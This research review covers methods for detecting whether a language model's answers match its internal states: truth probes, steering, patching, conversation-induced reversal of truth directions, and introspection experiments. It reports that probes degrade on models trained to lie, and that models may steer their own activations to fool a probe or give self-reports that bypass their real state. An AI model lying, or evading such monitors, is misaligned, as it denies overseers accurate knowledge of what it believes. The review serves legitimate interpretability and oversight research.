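A probe for "true and widely believed" is as consistent as a probe for truth. The two probes differ on true statements that few people believe, the cases where an examiner would most want to know what the model has computed.

CCS also can't measure a degree of belief. If a model is 60 percent sure of a statement, probabilities of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation give a loss of 0.16, but 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Fitting therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however unsure the model is.

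An examiner can answer part of the objection by including true statements that most people reject and false ones that most accept, which separates truth from popularity. This deals with only one property that could be mistaken for truth, and nobody can list them all. von Klinski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their role-play results and call for training data in which truth varies independently of related concepts.

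### Later evidence

Probes can generalise across domains, as those that Mendozza and Søgaard fitted to diverse data did. They fitted some probes to a layer's overall activations and others to single attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, and found the results from the heads especially encouraging. But the probes were only moderately coherent, and it is risky to judge a single disputed answer with a probe that is sometimes inconsistent.

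Probes also seem to work better on larger models. A researcher commenting on *how well do truth probes generalise*, a post comparing methods of fitting probes, reported that truth probes generalised better in larger versions of LLaMA-2. Cooney and colleagues likewise found that lie detectors, including two probes, improved with capability across 31 open models prompted to lie. But the probes did much worse on the models trained to lie, so the team concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

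#### Probes of a forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives a forecast and a probability that the forecast is correct. They fitted the probe to predict from the model's activations whether the forecast would be correct.

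The researchers then removed one article at a time, for 1,303 comparisons, and added a misleading article in another 489 cases. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 83.6 percent of the 1,792 cases. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. When they removed articles, the change in the written reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the forecast.

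In 460 of the removals, the stated probability moved by more than 5 points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same articles, but the probe's output still moved in the right direction in 78.5 percent of them. Some of the 107 may be false alarms, because each probability was an average of only three replies, and a change of 5 points could be random variation rather than an effect that the reasoning left out.

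In this experiment, the probe, which Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector, mostly agreed with the model's stated forecast. This gives some support to the view that the forecast tracks an internal state. The written explanation, however, often didn't reflect the change, though an explanation that omits an influence isn't necessarily a lie.

The probe was also better calibrated than the model. When the model's stated confidence was 93 percent, it was right 70 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points for the model's statements and 4.4 for the probe. But the two were equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.76, so the probe's advantage lay in correcting for the model's overconfidence, which it had learned to do from labelled outcomes, as Liu and colleagues' probes had. After the researchers used labelled examples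 to adjust one model's stated confidence on mathematics problems, its average gap was slightly smaller than the probe's (12.5 points against 14.3).

### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can accurately detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. For example, if the campaign office's message uses British spelling, a probe could probably detect this in the activations, even though the spelling doesn't affect the poverty figure the model gives.

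One way to test whether the model uses a signal is steering, which changes the signal directly. While the model processes a statement, the examiner replaces the activations a with

a + c · w/‖w‖,

where w/‖w‖ is the truth direction scaled to length 1 and c sets the size and sign of the push. Suppose the text states that the poverty rate was above 5 percent, and he pushes the activations for that statement towards "false". He then asks in separate branches "Is that right?" and "Is that wrong?" If the model now treats the statement as false, the answers should be "no" and "yes". If both are "no", the push may only have made that word more likely. He should repeat the test with random directions and the same c, since any large enough push can disrupt a model.

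Successful steering, such as Mendozza and Søgaard's, shows that the probe's direction can influence the output, but the model may not rely on that direction without intervention. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere or may already have used it at an earlier layer.

Patching avoids some of these problems by using activations that the model produced itself. The examiner runs the model on two texts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used patching in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* to study texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world.

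Steele and colleagues located the part of the activations that carried the colour for one type of question and transferred it to the other. They report that in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this moved the result 87 to 95 percent of the way to the transferred colour, compared with a baseline of 3 percent. The same part therefore seems to carry both Anna's belief and the real colour, and a separate mechanism selects the one needed to answer the question. A probe that read "blue" from the shared part could not show whether the model was treating blue as a fact or as Anna's mistake.

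The same reasoning applies to a suspected lie. Suppose the probe indicates a poverty rate of 11.4 percent, but the model answers "9 percent". If the examiner changes the internal figure to 20 percent and the answer stays at 9, the answer probably doesn't depend on that figure. If the answer rises to 16 percent, it does depend on the internal figure, even though it doesn't match it. A speaker who always understates the rate would behave like this, because he needs the true figure to choose a lower one.

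### The access this requires

An examiner who uses a model through a website can't do any of this.

| What the examiner can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Read the replies | Neutral questions, consistency checks, challenges |
| Read token probabilities | Token probability and P(True) as well |
| Record activations | Probes and CCS |
| Change activations during a run | Steering and patching |

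The methods in the last two rows require either a copy of the model's weights or help from whoever holds them. None of the methods changes the weights. The probe itself needs little computing power, so most of the hardware is needed to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory, and one with 70 billion takes up about 140.

The examiner also needs a new probe for each model, because the same position in two models' activations can mean different things. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) fits a separate lie-detection probe to each of four open models, then tests it on kinds of lie not used to fit it. Suitable examples were scarce even for these models, and only Llama had data for all three of those kinds. Developers keep the weights of models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra private, so an outside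 examiner has to persuade the developer to run the tests or grant access to the activations.

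## When the conversation changes the internal state

Suppose a campaign worker spends ten messages telling a model that poverty has almost disappeared, then asks for the 2020 rate. The model answers "4 percent". A probe of the model's activations scored "the rate was above 5 percent" as true before the conversation, but now scores it as false. The answer matches the activations and may pass a test of sensitivity. But the conversation produced both the answer and the current activations, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer reflects an internal state that existed beforehand.

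The question also changes the state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a simple demonstration in which a model secretly picks a number and replies at temperature zero until the user asks for the number. Every run passes through identical states up to that point. The final reply is then sampled at a higher temperature, and if the model names different numbers across runs, the differences must have arisen during that reply.

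### A direction that survives "opposite day"

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measured how far a conversation can move a truth direction. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used a language model to write yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". General questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a language model. Topic questions were about the subject of a particular conversation.

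The researchers added each possible answer after each question and recorded the activations as Gemma processed the word "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They fitted a logistic regression on 90 percent of the general questions to predict from the activations whether an answer was correct, and kept the rest for testing.

Their first version failed a simple test in which a user told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, followed by two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to 11.8 percent, as expected if it was following the instruction. But the regression's scores also reversed, rating wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The regression may have learned which answer was appropriate, which is usually the correct one.

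Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the fitting data, labelled with the real answers, so the new direction had to separate correct from incorrect answers whether or not Gemma was playing the game. They also chose a layer where the regression worked on held-out general questions, including in the conversations they planned to study.

### The margin score

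The margin score measures how well the regression separates correct from incorrect answers. If φ(q, a) is its score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers,

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

The margin is positive when correct answers score higher overall and negative when incorrect answers do. The following example uses two questions and invented scores.

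| Question | Correct answer | Correct minus incorrect, before | Correct minus incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on an X-ray? | No | 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5 | −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5 |
| Does the idea of chakras come from India? | Yes | 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.0 = 0.5 |
| Margin | | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The margin becomes negative even though the second question still comes out right, so an examiner should also look at the individual questions. The sum grows with the number of questions, so to compare two sets of different sizes, the examiner should divide each set's margin by the number of questions in that set.

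A change that lowers every score by the same amount does not affect the margin, which measures only the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Something like this happened in one of the conversations, where both kinds of answer moved towards "non-factual".

### Two conversations that reversed the scores

The researchers placed two conversations in Gemma's context as though it had written them. One was part of a published exchange between a person and another model about that model's consciousness. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of Indian tradition, and ends by calling itself a god.

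In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed about the same, while the margin for topic questions went from positive to negative. These accuracies show that Gemma's answers changed too.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
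| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Gemma got none of the chakra questions right. Answering "yes" to everything would have got about half of them right, so Gemma was not just answering "yes" every time. Because the scores reversed along with the answers, a lie detector built on this direction would have tended to classify the false answers as sincere.

The chakra conversation gives clearer evidence than the consciousness questions. For those questions, the researchers had to count denials of conscious experience as factual, which is more open to dispute.

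### What the reversal depends on

The effect occurs whether or not the model wrote its side of the conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and had Gemma generate the replies, the topic scores reversed in much the same way.

The scores can also change back quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it, and Gemma's scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In another test, the researchers extended the chakra conversation so that the user asks for a review and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin recovered substantially but did not become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

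Similar content had much less effect when the context made clear that it was fiction. The scores hardly changed after a user asked for and received a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious changed them more, but much less than the conversations did.

Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Evidence from other model families is limited. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so the researchers had no usable baseline for the longer tests.

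Steering also became unreliable. The researchers fitted another direction to the token just before the answer and pushed the activations along it. With no conversation in the context, the push made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions. On consciousness, the effect was more consistent before and after. An examiner therefore can't assume that an intervention tested in a fresh conversation will work the same way later. The experiment also doesn't show whether the margin's direction influences the answers, because it used a different direction.

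### Three readings of a reversed score

A reversed score could mean that the model has changed its belief, that it has taken on a different role, or that the probe no longer measures truth.

#### A changed belief

Conversations can contain evidence, so a model should sometimes change its view during one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim whether the user or someone else asserts it. They shift further when the claim seems better supported or its source more reliable. This resembles updating a belief, though the paper adds that an assertion can influence a model more than its value as evidence justifies.

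Tran, Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger showed in *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (2026) that one model's assertion can also shift another's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. The two models were working together on a task, where trusting a partner can be reasonable. Gemma's shift is harder to justify, because a replayed script in which the assistant calls itself a god gives little reason to believe what it says about chakras.

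#### A changed role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the activations reorganise to fit whichever role the model is playing. One of them is Murray Shanahan, who helped develop the role-play account of language models. Their best evidence is the scripted argument, because it would be strange for a belief to reverse every time the speaker changed. The weak effect of stories also fits this view, since a model that writes a story on request is still playing an assistant.

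A model can take on a role without losing the information that the role contradicts. Gemma could represent the chakra teacher's view and still have the information needed to reject it, just as the models that Steele and colleagues tested kept Anna's belief separate from the facts.

The self-critique is weaker evidence for this reading. It gave the model a new role, but it also gave reasons for dropping the earlier claims, so a change of belief could explain the recovery too. The scores recovered only partly, and they should have recovered fully if the role alone determined them.

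#### A probe that no longer measures truth

The information may still be there but lie along a different direction. Let d be the difference between the activations for the correct and incorrect answers to one question. For a linear probe with weights w, the question adds

w·d = ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

to the margin, where θ is the angle between w and d. If θ grows from 40 to 80 degrees and nothing else changes, the question's contribution falls by 77 percent. Beyond 90 degrees it becomes negative, even if another probe could still separate the answers perfectly.

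In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to see how added text changes the direction and length of the vectors that represent statements' truth. Text that conflicted with what a model had learned in training changed these vectors more than text that agreed with it.

A probe may also have measured something other than truth from the start. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed in a one-layer toy model that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so the direction helps the model predict text. In a large model, a direction that arose this way might partly encode which claims fit the current text. Those claims are true in an encyclopedia but often false in the chakra conversation.

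Fitting the regression on opposite-day examples doesn't rule this out. Someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so a direction for "what the current speaker sincerely believes" would also fit those examples, but it would reverse when the speaker became someone who believes in chakras.

### Telling the readings apart

The three readings predict different results if the examiner changes the role, the evidence or the probe separately.

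| Test | Changed belief | Changed role | Probe no longer measures truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the role without arguing against the claim | The score stays reversed | The score returns | The score may do either |
| Keep the role and vary the evidence | The score follows the strength of the evidence | The score mostly follows the role | The score may follow wording or familiarity |
| Give the model a new task that depends on the claim | It works from the claim in and out of the role | It works from the claim only in the role | It may work from the true answer despite the reversed score |
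| Refit the probe during the conversation | The new probe also gives the reversed verdict | The new probe also gives it while the role lasts | The new probe gives the original verdict |

None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, telling a model to drop its role may suggest that the user wants the conventional answer, and a model can carry a role into a new task. On Shanahan's account, the model has no beliefs apart from its roles, so an examiner could at most find a role that is unusually hard to dislodge.

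A model asked for its own view may still answer in its assigned role. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) studied agents in group discussions and asked them private questions that never entered the chat. The original wording told the agent to use its knowledge and the discussion. When the researchers instead asked what the agent itself believed, 86.4 percent of the answers that had been false stayed false, and only 9.1 percent became true. Most of the false answers were therefore more than summaries of the discussion. But the agent's assigned persona remained in its instructions, so its "own" answer may still have been the persona's.

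Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined a truth probe with behavioural tests of whether a model defends a claim when challenged and whether it reasons from the claim. In their models with trained personas, a statement's probe score helped predict whether the model would defend it. A probe that responded only to wording would be unlikely to predict this. But they warn that behaviour and probes can each mislead when used alone.

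### Taking readings during a conversation

Before the conversation starts, the examiner should record the model's answers and activations on the topic questions and on a set of unrelated control questions, using the same instructions as in the conversation. If the model or the probe does no better than guessing on the topic at this stage, as Qwen3 did on consciousness, the examiner can't interpret a later change.

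He then repeats the readings after every turn, each in its own branch. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models' beliefs change as evidence arrives, works this way. It asks a two-option question twice, with the options swapped, and averages each answer's probability across the two orders so that a preference for "A" or "B" cancels out. The question still affects the reading in its own branch, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking it might change the model's role.

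Control questions show whether a change is specific to the topic. If Mₜ is the average margin per question on the topic after turn t, and Cₜ is the average for the controls, the change specific to the topic is

(Mₜ − M₀) − (Cₜ − C₀).

Suppose the topic average falls from 3.0 to −1.0 and the control average from 4.0 to 3.5. The topic-specific change is −4.0 − (−0.5) = −3.5. If both averages had fallen by 4 points, the likelier explanation would be that the probe works badly in long conversations.

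Control questions must be unrelated to both the conversation's topic and the role the model plays in it. Gemma's accuracy on seemingly neutral questions about its identity fell to 63.3 percent after a conversation in which the assistant called itself a god. Questions about physics or geography would have been safer. For the campaign conversation, the examiner might ask whether sound travels through a vacuum, but not whether unemployment rose in 2020.

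#### Rechecking and refitting the probe

A probe fitted to single statements may not work in a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs to plain text, then tested it on new statements in the chat format. It still ranked true statements above false ones almost as well as in plain text. In Llama, though, this worked only at the deeper layers, and the probe did no better than chance at the shallow ones. The chat format also shifted the scores up or down, so the researchers compared the gaps between scores instead of the scores themselves.

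*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing instruction to think about truths and lies in the conversation helped significantly. An examiner who uses such an instruction should also include it in the baseline, because it becomes part of the context.

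If the probe fails on the controls, the examiner needs to refit it on activations from conversations like the one he is studying. *When Context Changes* (2026), a study of how models handle facts that change during a dialogue, shows how to test such a probe. The study keeps all the examples from one dialogue together, so the probe is never tested on a dialogue it was fitted to. It also repeats the fitting with shuffled labels and controls for prompt length when comparing scores.

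The examiner should refit the probe on the control questions and then apply it to the chakra questions. A probe fitted to the chakra questions, with their real answers as labels, might learn to recover those answers regardless of what the model currently treats as true.

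## Asking the model to report on itself

Probes need access to a model's activations and may stop working partway through a conversation. If a model could reliably describe its own internal states, an examiner could just ask it. How far the examiner can trust the answer depends on what the question is about.

### Three questions about one belief

An examiner might ask a model "Was the US poverty rate in 2020 above 5 percent?", "Do you believe that it was above 5 percent?" or "What is happening in your activations as you consider this?" The first question is about the world, and the model answers it from what it learned in training. The model can also answer the second without examining itself, even though that question seems to be about the model. The third is about the model's own computation, which its training data is very unlikely to describe.

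The philosopher Alex Byrne defends a similar account of human self-knowledge in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018). To find out whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window. If you conclude that it is, you can correctly report that you believe so, even if the water is actually coming from a neighbour's hose. Philosophers call this procedure transparent because you look through the question about your mind to the one about the weather. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel distinguish this procedure from a dedicated capacity to inspect one's internal states.

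A model can follow the same procedure by working out whether the rate was above 5 percent and putting "I believe" in front of the result. Its answer may then track an internal state, because changing the activations that carry the poverty rate would change its answers to both questions. An examiner studying beliefs about the world therefore usually gains nothing by asking what the model believes instead of what is true, and asking about belief may work less well if developers have trained the model to deny having beliefs. A model also can't use transparency to learn why it reached a conclusion, or whether the user's opinion influenced it.

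### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that this sentence sounds absurd although it could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half contradicts what the first half implied. A model that has learned this connection should not answer "yes" about poverty and then deny believing its answer.

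Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise the absurdity. They attributed 200 such sentences to a speaker called Robin and asked whether what she said made sense. Almost all the models accepted them more often than outright contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. The researchers then changed the scene so that Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second half as her own comment. This removes the absurdity, because reading a line aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. The table shows how the new scene changed the models' average acceptance, in percentage points.

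| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models had therefore not just memorised that a certain string of words is bad. They might still have been applying a remembered rule instead of thinking about what Robin would say. To find out, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each one. Separately, they told the model that she had said it and asked how likely each situation was. If M is the sentence and s a situation, a listener who reasons about the speaker should follow

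P(s | M) ∝ P(s) · P(M | s).

Such a listener would rule out any situation in which, by its own ratings, Robin would never say the sentence. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting always did this. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Many models rated her as likely to say that the walkway was unsafe and certain not to say the paradoxical sentence. When told that she had said it, they still accepted this situation as a possible explanation. These errors became more common with reasoning, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89 percent of the time.

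Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The questions were all about Robin, so the study doesn't show how a model's own assertions relate to its internal states. But a model that has learned the rule can make "p" and "I believe p" agree within a conversation whatever its activations contain, so their agreement is poor evidence of introspection.

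### What would count as an introspective report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, which rules out claims to knowledge the model lacks. It must also be grounded, meaning it passes the sensitivity test. When a model describes itself as a transformer, the standard type of language model, the description is accurate but probably not grounded, because the model learned it in training.

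Internality requires a model's internal state to influence its report without passing through text the model has already written. A report of tampering based only on the model's strange earlier replies doesn't meet this requirement, because any reader of the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

The last criterion is that the model has a metacognitive representation, meaning that it represents the state itself. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while pushing its activations towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the push makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model may not have represented that it was thinking about love before it produced the word. A transparent report of a belief about poverty can also fail this criterion, because the model has to represent poverty to make the report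 but does not have to represent its belief.

Lindsey looks only for indirect evidence of such representations. He asks the model questions that it can't answer just by saying the pushed word, such as whether it notices an unusual thought.

### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

A model's report on itself can come from its internal states and still give an examiner no information that he couldn't have learned from the transcript. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* allows for this possibility.

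This 2025 paper proposes a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it draws on the model's internal activity at the time to give insight into how the model works. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes a sentence and then correctly identifies its own temperature setting.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too easy. They require privileged access, meaning that the model's way of learning about its state must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they asked models to write a "crazy" sentence, the models generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and after a "factual" sentence they reported a low one. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just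 as well. The models had apparently judged the setting from the style of the text.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model does simply because the two were trained differently. The study therefore tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction to see whether each model's answers about language matched its own word probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. It found no evidence of privileged access.

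Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, got a more positive result after training models to predict their own answers. They asked questions such as "If you were asked to complete this number sequence, would your answer be even or odd?" and checked the prediction by giving the model the sequence in a separate conversation. The model could not reason in writing first. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. With 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

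The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B, using the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave differently without telling it about the change, and its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour. But self-prediction failed on longer outputs such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

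Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then report a property of that answer. This resembles Byrne's procedure, since the model answers a question about itself by doing what the question asks about. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, but they don't accept that it would involve the model representing its own states. An examiner could still use such reports to learn how a model would answer a question, though asking the question directly is more reliable.

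### Putting a concept into the activations

To test grounding, Lindsey changed a model's internal state and asked the model about it. He recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to its activations in another conversation. He told the model beforehand that he might inject a "thought." In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with shouting. It reported the thought immediately, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own earlier words.

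With injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injection is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use. He could verify only the detection and the name, so the rest of a reply, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to asking a model whether it meant what it said. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model said it had intended the word. Its account of its intention therefore depended partly on earlier activations, but by changing those activations he could make it claim an intention it had never had.

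*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examines how injecting a concept into a model leads the model to report it. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a fixed text, or injected nothing, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A random guess at the position would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
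|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The figures cover only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for concepts in general. Injecting random directions of the same size didn't work, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the reports.

Two groups of attention heads produced the answer. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an undisturbed run, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the position. So a model can hold information about its own state that a separate mechanism keeps out of its answer.

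### What the injection experiments leave open

Singh and colleagues argue that the models in such experiments may notice only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test Lindsey's own models this way because outsiders cannot access Claude's activations.

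*A mechanistic study* counts detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so part of this dispute is about definitions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying the injected concept. This is a more practical worry for an examiner, because a report that something is odd doesn't tell him what the model believes.

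The information that models use in these tasks may also be unusually easy to access. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and compared how well a model and a probe could identify it at several stages of training. Early in training, the probe found the right sentence in 98.3 percent of trials, while the model was at chance (11.1 percent). In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe scored above chance, at 37.2 percent. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any mechanism for self-inspection, and the model only has to learn to use it.

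The 89.6 percent figure also comes from the best-performing setting. Injecting at a later layer with the same relative strength reduced it to 37.7 percent. So a low score in one setting doesn't prove that a model can't report its states. Even a high score provides little evidence about whether the model could explain why it gave a particular answer.

#### Reports about competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models about something closer to belief. They gave a model a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly its activations represented the true and the false answer while it reasoned. They sorted these strengths into three levels, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the level for new ones.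 Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concluded that models can monitor their beliefs.

Singh and colleagues then fitted probes using only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its first layer. These probes had no access to the belief that the model was supposedly monitoring, but they were still right 48 to 57 percent of the time. This shows that the task can be solved without privileged access. It doesn't show that the models used the same shortcut, because the probes could be fitted on up to 450 examples, many more than the 30 in the prompt.

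#### Controlling a state without describing it

If a model could set its activations at will, it could mislead a probe. Lindsey found that models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when he told them to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had four open models write the same sentence 50 times and gave them a score from a probe of their activations after each attempt. This task was harder because the models had to raise the score without being told what it measured.

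In the main example, the probe's output rose about equally whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Some other settings showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This is mildly reassuring for examiners who use probes, though the models were small and had not been trained on the task.

### Trained reports that bypass the state

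Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate without grounding them in the internal states they describe. Suppose developers train a model to report how strongly its activations represent a high poverty rate. If questions that mention the Census Bureau usually produce a strong representation, the model may learn to report a high value whenever those words appear. Its reports would be accurate on similar questions even though they would not depend on the representation.

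Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this causal bypass. They trained small models to report internal values, such as the activation of one neuron, that they could measure and change exactly. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the natural values on new text. But when the researchers replaced a value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially in late layers. They recommend comparing how well reports match natural values with how well they match replaced ones.

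| Natural values | Replaced values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The report bypasses the state |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects the disturbance but cannot read the normal state |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report depends on the state |

Injection experiments alone test only replaced values, while most questions an examiner would ask concern natural ones.

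To repair the bypass, Tang and colleagues also replaced the value at random during training and taught the model to report the replacement. Leaving out a term that limits other changes to the model, they minimised

w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on replaced values),

where w sets the balance between the two. This largely fixed the reports on replaced values and kept those on natural values accurate. The new ability extended to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that the training had left out. A belief is also much harder to locate and replace than the activation of one neuron, so the same training may not be possible for reports of belief.

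### What stated confidence reports

When a model states that it is 90 percent sure, it is also reporting on itself. Verbalised confidence is supposed to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it was better at predicting something else. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

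gap = AUC for predicting the decision − AUC for predicting correctness.

Verbalised confidence had an average gap of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, while the average gap for the probability of the answer's tokens was close to zero.

Verbalised confidence may measure only correctness even if it predicts a model's decision to answer better than it predicts correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalised confidence that the token probability could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This suggests that verbalised confidence also measures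 something other than correctness, assuming that the token probability captures most of the information about correctness in the model's confidence. That assumption is less plausible for models that reason first.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same difference. Just after the model answered, and before it was told it could withhold the answer, a probe predicted with an AUC of about 0.94 whether it would do so. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with verbalised confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

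Verbalised confidence may therefore track an internal tendency to stick with an answer, even though the number is presented as the chance that the answer is right. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict decisions well. Nobody disputed the model's answers in Kumaran's study, so we don't yet know whether the same internal state predicts which answers the model keeps when challenged.

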